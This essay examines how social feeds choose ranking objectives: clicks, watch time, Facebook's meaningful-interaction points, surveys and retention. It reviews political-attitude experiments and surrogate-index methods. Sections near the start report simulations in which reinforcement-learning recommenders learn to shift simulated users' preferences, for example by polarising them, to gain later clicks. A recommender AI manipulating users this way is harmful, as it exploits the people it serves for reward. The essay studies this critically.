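The proposed remedy is to rotate learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that changes its users soon loses them to another learner. Google's method of drawing a fresh group of users every day has a similar effect. Rotation worked well in the simple tests but not in the toy news feed.

### Two simulations of feeds that change their users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe user tampering as a feed influencing people's preferences in order to get more reward later. Their definition compares the recommendation policy the system learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the two ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting user tampering. A feed can therefore change its users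 a great deal without tampering with them, provided it would have made the same recommendations anyway.

They then trained a Q-learning system on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It recommended 30 articles in a row to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Every article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, until that chance reached 75%.

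The system learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, even though the user rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session it recommended left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy with the centrist, because nothing it recommended could change that user's preferences.

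Research on real people gives some support for the polarising effect. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) summarises a 2018 experiment with 1,652 Americans, in which following a Twitter bot that reposted messages from the other political side hardened people's existing attitudes. But Kasirzadeh and Evans also assume that this hardening makes people click more, which the experiment did not show.

Their simulation also gives companies a reason to doubt that tampering is worthwhile, because deliberately polarising the simulated users brought in hardly any extra clicks. A crude alternative recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then used only the source that had done best. It earned about as much reward as the learned strategy, though its random phase would have polarised users a little by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a safety concern, because training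 kept arriving at the harmful strategy even though a safer one did nearly as well.

Feeds gained much more from looking ahead in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues. The simulation represents a person's tastes as a direction, measured in degrees. Everyone starts near 130°, and people become more predictable if their tastes move close to 80° or, especially, 270°. They also tend to adopt tastes that the feed will satisfy. The table gives each feed's total engagement, followed by what the same recommendations would have been worth to people with their original tastes.

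| Feed | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon feed got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting people's tastes into one small region. Judged by their original tastes, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The short-sighted feed shifted people's tastes in the same direction, but much less.

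Tastes also change for good reasons, so Carroll and colleagues don't want to freeze them. They estimate roughly how tastes would change without a recommender by using how they change when recommendations are random. Their penalised feed is rewarded for recommendations that would also suit a person's original tastes and the tastes she would have developed under random recommendations. They describe the loss of engagement as slight. It is about 8% compared with the short-sighted feed, but about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon feed.

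All the people in this study were simulated, and the researchers chose the conditions so that a long-horizon feed would act on its incentive. They write that nobody has yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate preferences in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced that the team had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", although the study didn't examine any system in actual use.

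### Reinforcement learning in real feeds

Some companies do use reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that led to significant improvements in live systems, and Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's general platform for reinforcement learning. Facebook used it, among other things, to decide which notifications to send, which is a simpler problem than ordering a whole feed. The ranking model that X documented in 2026 predicts people's reactions to one post at a time, so the model's own objective doesn't include how a post affects their later behaviour.

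A company may also use reinforcement learning only to plan the next few posts. That could teach a feed not to show nine dog videos in a row, but it would not reward the feed for changing someone's politics over a year. What the feed learns depends on how far ahead the training counts rewards and how much weight it gives later ones, and companies rarely publish either.

The dates are also a problem for Russell's argument. He was writing in 2019 about political changes already under way, yet most of the company research these papers cite appeared in 2018 or later. Companies may have used the method before they published anything, but the short-sighted models of the time are a more likely explanation for whatever effect feeds had.

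### Experiments on political attitudes

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. In one experiment they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and in others they reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or the other political attitudes the researchers measured. The chronological feed did substantially change the political content people saw and reduced their engagement.

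Evidence from YouTube is mixed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) recounts that researchers have traced paths to radical channels through YouTube's recommendations. Other studies found little evidence that YouTube puts people in filter bubbles, where they see only views like their own. Such paths may exist even if few viewers follow them, and those who do may have already held radical views.

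Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a reason why the 2020 experiments found nothing. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

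Switching it on changed some opinions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked one were

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime,
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president.

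On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't move measurably either way.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is the accounts that people follow. The ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed keeps showing those accounts' posts. After seven weeks, conservative accounts' share of the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher among people who had tried the ranked one. If Facebook's ranking worked this way, switching it off in 2020 would have come too late to undo its influence. But the researchers can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed simply react differently from those who keep the default.

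The shift on X doesn't quite fit Russell's argument. A feed that made people predictable by pushing them towards the nearest extreme should have moved both sides. Democrats' opinions barely changed, though the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. Neither switch affected how strongly people identified with a party or how much they disliked the other one (affective polarisation).

Re-ranking posts can also change how people feel about the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people, which moved posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms up or down the feed. This shifted people's warmth towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of these posts also made people sadder and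 angrier straight away.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment around the 2024 US election. They used a browser extension to re-rank the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months. A control group kept the normal feeds, and five other groups got feeds designed to be constructive, for example by promoting posts that people in both parties would value or by adding reliable news.

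On average, the alternatives reduced the index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, while the average American's gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. They reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

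Together, the experiments on X are good evidence that the order of a feed can affect political attitudes, though the effects over weeks or months are usually small. A small shift in millions of people could matter in a close election. The experiments don't measure the effects of many years of ranked feeds.

### Whether clicks are the reason

X's ranked feed could have shifted users' opinions even if the shift made them no more likely to click. Its posts had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. It also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and somewhat more from conservatives. A feed that picks popular posts without regard to their effect on later clicks might produce this mix, and people may be persuaded by what they happen to see.

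A platform owner's preferences may matter too. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared ranked and chronological feeds of the same users on Twitter, before it became X. The ranked feeds concentrated attention on fewer accounts, in large part because they gave disproportionate exposure to Elon Musk. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X's default feed showed more from the far-right AfD than from any other party. It attributed the prominence of parties at both extremes partly to engagement and partly to unknown factors connected with party affiliation.

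A feed can also become more extreme while its users stay the same. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed treats outrage as interest and fills up with posts that provoke it. If a woman replies furiously to a post she hates, a model that counts replies as a success will rank similar posts higher in her feed, even if her politics haven't changed.

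To test Russell's claim, researchers would need to separate the effect of changed users from the effect of changed posts. A post-period like Google's would do this. After several months in which one group saw more extreme political posts, both groups would get the same feed, and any extra clicks from the first group would come from changes in its members. Researchers would still need to know whether the feed had chosen those posts because they would change users in this way. A company could test this by training two copies of its system, one with the normal γ and one with a γ of 0, and comparing what they recommend. The recommendations might also differ for harmless reasons, such as one copy showing more variety, so somebody would have to examine the differences closely.

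Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues ran such a test. In both experiments, the groups were seeing different posts while the researchers measured their engagement, so a rise in engagement could have come from the posts, from changes in the users, or from both. In the three simulations, we know exactly why the software changed its users, but the users aren't real. Google's ad studies come closest, but they are about attention to ads, not political views.

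### Whether changed users would bring in more revenue

Russell moves from clicks to revenue in a single phrase, but changing someone's politics raises revenue only if it increases the number of users, the time they spend on the feed, the ad load or the price of ads.

People who convert to a political cause may well spend more time on the app and open it more often. But unless the software can pick out the likely converts, it has to show the posts that convert them to other users too. Suppose a feed moves a tenth of its users towards the extremes, and those users then spend 5% more time on it. That raises total time by 0.5%, a gain the company loses if one user in 200 leaves because there is too much anger in the feed.

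Driving people away can even improve a feed's measured performance. Suppose half of a feed's users click on 4% of posts and the other half on 2%, for an average of 3%. If the less active half leaves, the click-through rate rises to 4%, though the company has lost half its audience. The total number of clicks would fall when people left, but a click-through rate or a measure of accuracy might not. Krueger and colleagues' toy news feed usually ended up with users of only one type.

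If feeds make users more predictable, ad prices could rise or fall. Predictable users might be easier to sell to, but if a man stops clicking on hiking videos and clicks only on news about party politics, the ad models have little evidence that he would buy boots.

The experiments on real users provide only indirect evidence. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, people who moved to X's ranked feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to say they had cut down their use of X. That feed also contained about a fifth more entertainment, which could explain this at least as well as their new opinions could.

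Stray and colleagues found that their less polarising feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Polarisation fell so little that it probably had no noticeable effect on time, and the new posts themselves are a likelier cause of the changes. The increase on X is therefore probably weak evidence against the idea that polarised users are much more valuable to a feed. Stray and colleagues conclude that a company could show less divisive posts without necessarily hurting its business, although they measured time and not revenue.

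## Replacing clicks with watch time, surveys and retention

YouTube discovered the problem with clicks after it had become very good at maximising them. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011, the team's main measure was views, which machine learning soon increased greatly. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that the team then noticed people were moving from video to video without finishing them. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and leave to try another video. Each failed attempt still added a view, so the software counted it as a success.

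### YouTube's switch to watch time

On 15 March 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching, and views fell by about 20% in a day. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told creators that it favoured videos that lengthened a viewing session, so a suggested video also got credit for what people watched after it. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also expected more revenue for its partners, the creators who share its ad income.

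Watch time was clearly a better target than clicks for a company that sells ads, because time is one of the quantities multiplied together to give revenue. A video that people abandon after ten seconds has little room for an ad, and Goodrow told Business Insider that people who spent longer on the site would see more ads. Some creators lost income because of the change. One man called to complain that he had quit his job to make videos, which Goodrow considered misleading, and could no longer pay his mortgage.

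It is less clear whether total viewing time rose. YouTube wrote that it increased immediately, while Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that views and total time had both fallen. Softpedia's figures show the average view lengthening by 17%, from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. Combined with a 20% drop in views, that would leave the total about 7% lower. But the 20% was a one-day drop, so the two figures don't cover the same period, and YouTube had better data than anyone outside the company.

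The effect on retention is also poorly documented. Cunningham and colleagues credit the change with a long-term increase in retention, citing a 2021 post by Goodrow. That post reports the drop in views but gives no retention figure. Goodrow told Business Insider only that just as many people were visiting the site as before.

Watch time also had faults. Some creators made their videos longer, hoping to gain more minutes, and others made them shorter so that a larger share of viewers would finish. YouTube warned that neither tactic would work because it measured the whole viewing session. A more serious problem was that people can spend a long time on things they don't value. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube was then planning a new measure called "quality watch time".

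YouTube's experience with tabloid-style videos suggests that some of this material didn't even increase watch time for long. When the company demoted such videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, and a team that ended the test then would have dropped the change. By three months, watch time had recovered and passed that of a group without the demotion. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube puts the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months.

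YouTube had meanwhile started to survey viewers. One survey asks them to rate a video from one to five stars, and YouTube counts the minutes they watched as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never get a survey about most of what they watch, so YouTube trains a model on the available answers to predict the missing ratings. It checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training.

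Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, said he thought of measuring satisfaction after watching a commencement speech by David Foster Wallace and realising that nothing in the data showed how much he had liked it. By then, according to Arab News, YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users and giving less weight to thumbs up and thumbs down. Its chief goal was still to maximise viewing time.

Surveys measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, so they can help to spread false videos. Goodrow conceded that viewers may be delighted with one claiming that the moon landing was faked. YouTube therefore uses ratings by human evaluators to overrule its predictions on some subjects. In 2019 it began to demote what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories, and the time Americans spent watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to then fell by 70%. The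 company says that many advertisers refuse to appear beside such videos, so they bring in less money per minute watched than other videos do, a difference that watch time doesn't measure.

YouTube never stopped using clicks in its system. According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube said in 2025 that click-through rate and watch time were still important signals alongside satisfaction.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

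In 2017, Facebook users were watching plenty of video but interacting less with each other, and comments, likes and reshares fell. People were also writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. So in January 2018, while YouTube was still maximising minutes watched, Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), even though it expected people to spend less time on the site. Mark Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being that would also be good for the business in the long term.

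Facebook had a little over a month to decide how many points each interaction was worth. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also studied experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, to estimate how many more posts people would write as a result. The points for the first half of 2018 were as follows:

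| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 (Metz) or 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| Comment, message or reshare with some substance | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as substantial if it contained at least about five different words. It then multiplied the points by a number for the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. This was meant to keep the measure focused on friends and family, but a stranger's substantial comment still earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from close friends if those counted in full. A holiday photo with 40 likes and five substantial comments from friends would get 190 points, while a quarrel in which strangers wrote 100 such comments would get 900.

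Adopting MSI seems to have worked as a business decision at first. In tests run in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to a 2019 research note cited by Metz, MSI was also good for revenue and time spent on the News Feed throughout 2018. Both accounts may be right, since time on the feed can rise while time on the whole platform falls. Internal evidence that a new ranking objective raised revenue is rare, though neither account gives the size of the gain.

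The benefit was uneven and didn't last. By April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a mix of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

Publishers had adapted within months. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to Facebook about a BuzzFeed post on things that white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content because their other work had trouble spreading. Peretti had his own reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the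 comments on them were more negative, as did links to 13 other publishers and sites, so a publisher that started an argument would have gained clicks as well as comments.

Political parties told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, and Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks drew the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and it was easier for them to blame Facebook than themselves. A later study found that American Republican groups gained engagement on Facebook after the change, but its researchers told Engadget that they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm (*Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*).

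Facebook reversed much of this piece by piece. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on how likely people further down a chain of reshares were to comment on or share them. When staff proposed doing the same for other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", in the words of an employee's memo. Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for good relationships and a healthy business, but two years later it treated a fall in MSI as a reason in itself to reject an improvement.

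Facebook took longer to reduce the weight of the anger emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, reported that each emoji reaction had counted as five likes since 2017. Facebook later cut "angry" to 1.5 points and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. The people who proposed zero had considered 0.5 and asked the communications department which figure would be easier to defend in public. According to Werdmuller's summary of the Post's report, the cut to zero had no effect on engagement, so Facebook seems to have gained nothing from weighting anger. In 2021 it stopped giving political posts any extra weight for predicted comments and shares.

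### What happens when platforms ask

The surveys used to set MSI's weights covered kinds of interaction, not particular posts. In an item-level survey, users instead answer a question about something they have just seen, such as whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report on already used such surveys in ranking. A platform can show them to a random sample of users, which avoids one of the worst faults of engagement data, that most of it comes from a small number of very active people. The surveys are also hard to game, because a publisher can't easily organise a crowd to answer a question that appears at random.

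Survey answers are scarce, so models have to predict the rest. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Suppose predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, and a feed shows the tenth of posts with the highest predicted answers. With perfect predictions, those posts would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean survey score. With a correlation of 0.2, they would average 0.35 above it. That is still a gain, and a platform can add it to whatever it gets from clicks and viewing time.

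Survey answers depend heavily on wording. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They rarely give ratings below four out of five, which is why a YouTube survey in 2018 had one unfavourable option and four favourable ones, ending with "absolutely outstanding". A company can also get the answer it wants by choosing the question. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation, so it could demote misinformation and cite users' opinions as the reason.

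Facebook's tests of survey models had mixed results. In 2020, ranking political posts by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days. In another test, the company trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often, and the team decided to try something else, according to The New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. The drop in visits is unsurprising, since the question was about a post's effect on society rather than whether it interested the user.

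Buttons that let people reject a post give some of the same information without a survey. Facebook users press them about once for every 200 positive reactions. Yet when Facebook used those rejections to predict dislikes, its "worth your time" score rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Meta has also noticed that some people like a post and then ask to see fewer similar ones. A model trained only on likes would predict that they want more.

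In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by item-level surveys improves retention, although several platforms had told them privately that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher retention. Two company reports have since claimed that it does. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey-based model in the final ranking stage of a social media platform. It reports substantial gains in engagement and retention from large A/B tests, as well as less exposure to low-quality posts. In January 2026 Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* announced a similar model for Facebook's short videos and reported gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction.

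Meta's survey asks "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). Secondary accounts disagree about how much it helped. Lakhani (2026), in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*, reports that precision in identifying what people want rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, while Social Media Today reports that the match with users' interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%. Neither figure measures retention, and outsiders haven't repeated the tests. A question about interests is easier for a company to act on than a question about the world, because people whose interests the feed satisfies are likely to stay.

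### Rewarding people for coming back

Retention is closer to revenue than any reaction to a single post, because revenue depends directly on the number of users. It also captures losses that engagement misses. Facebook withheld several of its demotions for poor posts from a random group of users. The demotions for clickbait and for ad-heavy sites made the most difference. After a month the group saw about 0.4% more posts and was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. This is the closest public experiment to a direct test of the gossip post, and the result fits the clickbait story, although the published summaries don't include the size of the eventual fall.

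Facebook saw a similar pattern with notifications. When it sent people only the relevant ones, they spent less time on the app at first but more after a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists both results as exceptions to the rule that changes seldom have opposite effects in the short and long run. Most of the 26 experts at the workshop behind the paper, who came from 15 platforms and 4 universities, thought this rule held. The paper names three cases where opposite effects are more common: changes to quality or relevance signals, very aggressive monetisation in games, and some price tests. Replacing clickbait with better posts in a feed is a change of the first kind.

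Like revenue, retention is hard to trace to one post. If a woman doesn't open the app on Tuesday, all 200 posts that she saw on Monday get the same label. Retention also responds slowly to changes in ranking. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that a change typically takes about a month to have half its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its limit along the usual exponential curve, a seven-day test picks up about 15% of the final effect.

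Reinforcement learning offers a way to divide the credit. The software keeps an estimate, V(s), of the future reward it can expect from a person in state s, where the state summarises what she has recently seen and done. After each post it computes

surprise = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is her new state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the reward is a visit, γ is close to 1, and people in her state make 10 more visits over the following month on average. People who have just sat through a forty-page slideshow make 9.98. The surprise is then −0.02, and the software lowers its estimate for showing slideshows to people like her without waiting to see whether she leaves. It can do this only because it has records of many others who passed through similar states.

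The discount factor, γ, sets how much future visits count. If it applies at every post and a person sees 200 posts a day, then with a γ of 0.95 tomorrow's visit is worth 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004 of a visit now, and the software will ignore it. To give tomorrow's visit 90% of its value, γ has to be about 0.9995. Each estimate then adds up thousands of small, noisy effects, which makes it hard to learn. Designers can instead reward something that comes sooner, as Zou and colleagues did when they included how quickly a person returned, but that is another proxy. A system trained this way also has an incentive to change its users, so a more faithful objective can bring a risk that click prediction lacks.

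### Predicting the long run from a short test

Most companies leave the ranking score short-sighted and try to improve the rule for launching changes. The best-known method is the surrogate index, which the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed to estimate long-term effects from short-term data. It works like this:

1. Take past records of people for whom the long-run outcome Y is already known, such as days of use over six months.
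2. Fit a model that predicts Y from the short-run signals S, such as first-week visits and comments, and from what was known about each person beforehand, X. The fitted value is the index, μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].
3. Run the new A/B test for a week or two and record S for everyone in it.
4. Calculate μ(S, X) for each person and subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

Suppose the fitted index for days of use over six months is 10 + 20 × (days of use in the first week) + 0.4 × (comments in the first week). A new ranking raises first-week use by 0.01 days per person and comments by 0.5. The estimated long-run effect is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 extra days per person. At Meta's 19 cents a day, that is worth about 8 cents a person.

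*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions for this to be correct. The test must assign people at random, as any A/B test does, and the relation between signals and outcome must be the same in the old records as in the new test. The third condition, surrogacy, is harder to meet. It requires that once we know S and X, knowing which version of the feed a person had doesn't help us predict Y. Surrogacy fails if the new ranking affects retention in a way the signals don't record. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that it also fails if something unobserved affects both the signals and the outcome.

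Free time is an obvious candidate. Suppose half of an app's users are busy, half have free evenings, and the company can't tell them apart in advance. In the old records, busy people click twice a week and use the app on 40 of the next 180 days, while the others click ten times a week and use it on 140. A line through these points gives an index of 15 + 12.5 × weekly clicks. The company then tests a feed with more clickbait. Everyone clicks once more a week, but the clickbait annoys them, and each person uses the app on one day fewer over the next 180 days.

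| | Busy users | Users with free time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly clicks, old feed | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Days of use, old feed | 40 | 140 | 90 |
| Weekly clicks, new feed | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Days of use predicted by the index | 52.5 | 152.5 | 102.5 |
| Actual days of use, new feed | 39 | 139 | 89 |

The index predicts a gain of 12.5 days, but the company loses one day. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises a signal that correlates with a better outcome but makes the outcome itself worse. The data and arithmetic are correct. People who click more do stay longer, but because they have more free time, not because they click. More records of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the wrong prediction. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the usual confidence intervals for these indices do not account for such errors.

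An early measure can also stop predicting retention once a team tries to raise it. In an example from the same workshop, a team finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up but no longer predicts activity on day 60.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data at Netflix with the effects measured on day 63. It used the simplest kind of index, which predicts the long-run value of a measure from its own early values. The predictions and the measured effects led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time, but that figure includes cases where neither showed a clear effect. The early predictions identified between 65% and 79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified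 launching.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared its index with actual revenue. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue, whereas choosing whom to target by one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between targeting by the index and targeting by true long-run revenue had low statistical power.

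Learning the index from past experiments should avoid the paradox in the table, because those experiments assigned what users saw at random, regardless of how much free time they had. But a group that happens to contain more enthusiasts will have more clicks in the first week and more visits six months later, even if the tested change did nothing. Across many experiments, these chance differences will make clicks appear to cause retention. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into halves and measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other, so that the chance differences in the two measurements are unrelated. However, few platforms have enough long experiments to learn from, and those they have are a biased selection, since teams quickly stop changes that are obviously bad. Participants in the workshop mostly preferred simple indices to elaborate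 ones, partly because managers want to know why a number changed.

### How much weight each signal should get

A feed that has clicks, minutes, comments and predicted survey answers has to combine them. Milli and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between three properties of a signal. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a person is to give the signal to an item she values than to one she doesn't. Noise is the error in predicting the signal. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for a producer to inflate the signal.

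In their model two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed. If users' interests are all that matters, the best weight on signal j is proportional to

value-faithfulness of j ÷ variance of the prediction errors for j

Suppose predicted survey answers have a faithfulness of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.4, while clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.04. The ratios of faithfulness to error variance are 2 for surveys and 5 for clicks, so clicks should get two and a half times the weight even though they are only a quarter as faithful. A company can therefore have a good reason to keep using clicks long after it has learned to distrust them. The example also suggests that spending money on more survey answers may help more than debating the weights.

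Strategy-robustness has no effect on the user in this model. Both producers find gaming equally hard, so they put the same effort into it and the ranking doesn't change. If two pages each beg for comments, neither gains on the other and both waste their effort. Producers are therefore better off when the feed gives more weight to signals that are hard to fake. But the result assumes that gaming leaves the items themselves unchanged, a limit the paper acknowledges for effort that improves quality. The Polish party that turned 80% negative did change its items, and a weight that is easy to exploit in that way can hurt users.

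Milli and colleagues tried the formula on links shared on Facebook in 2017, from a dataset of about 70 million links. They took the "love" reaction as the standard of value and scored the other reactions by their correlation with it. The resulting weights were highest for "love" and "wow", and produced more value by this standard than either Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored noise. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sites. However, the researchers only reordered old data, so no users saw these rankings, and their standard of value was itself a reaction.

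A company that aimed for later revenue instead of value to the user would face the attribution problem again, and Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus even on how to estimate weights that maximise retention. Experience at the platforms does give a rough ranking of signals. Long viewing is more informative than a brief look, a written comment more so than a like, and a bookmark or a follow more so than a glance or a passing reaction.

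### Nearer to revenue, to user welfare or to both

Watch time almost certainly tracked YouTube's revenue more closely than clicks did. Using it also helped viewers, as long as the alternative was videos with misleading thumbnails. Goodrow used himself as an example of when it stopped helping, since he stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Surveys account for that case if people answer candidly, but YouTube did not have to choose between satisfaction and watch time while satisfied viewers also watched more.

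Facebook's change looks better for the company than for its users. MSI was good for revenue in 2018, but Zuckerberg had publicly argued for it on the grounds of well-being. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months, though the share reporting the highest satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5%. Neither result is strong evidence that the change failed, because ranking changes typically shift broad measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, so even a worthwhile improvement could go unnoticed. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse, which is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument.

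Surveys about interests and clickbait demotions seem to have narrowed both gaps, because posts that people regret opening often also make them tire of the app. The "bad for the world" test did not narrow either one. It would have given users a feed they thought better for society, but it would have reduced visits to Facebook.

Whether retention is a good measure depends on why people return. Sending fewer pointless notifications gave Facebook's users less to ignore, and a year later they were spending more time on Facebook as a result. But a student who watches until three in the morning and opens the app again the next night also has high retention, and her visits look the same in the data as those of someone who is glad she came.

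## Whether the companies got what they wanted

Companies that rank feeds by engagement have grown rich, and some of them now face large legal bills over harm to teenagers. Some people conclude that the companies chose a poor objective, others that they chose a profitable one that harmed other people, and others that not much went wrong.

### Four readings of the same facts

On one reading, the companies gave their feeds the wrong objective and earned less as a result. The best evidence is YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's test of leaving clickbait in the feed. In both cases, the option that looked better in the early numbers did worse in the end. High revenue doesn't refute this, because a company can grow quickly and still earn less than it would have with a better feed.

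Other critics think the objective served the companies well but harmed other people. Platforms test so many changes that it would be odd if they had missed a cheap way to earn more for over a decade. The people harmed, such as students who can't get up for school and people whose neighbours believe the rumours in their feeds, can't charge Meta for their losses.

A defender of the companies would say that users got what they chose, since nobody has to open Instagram. The typical Facebook user surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues wanted about $31 to give the site up for a month. Only about a quarter of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues studied had been using the chronological feed, although it was available to all of them. On this view, people who call a feed harmful may simply dislike what others enjoy.

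The companies may also have suffered for the harm years later, through lawsuits, fines and rules about how they design their apps. If so, the objective was a mistake for them, even though it looked profitable for a decade.

More than one of these readings can be right, because a feed contains many kinds of post and the same objective may serve the company's interests for some kinds but not others.

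### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

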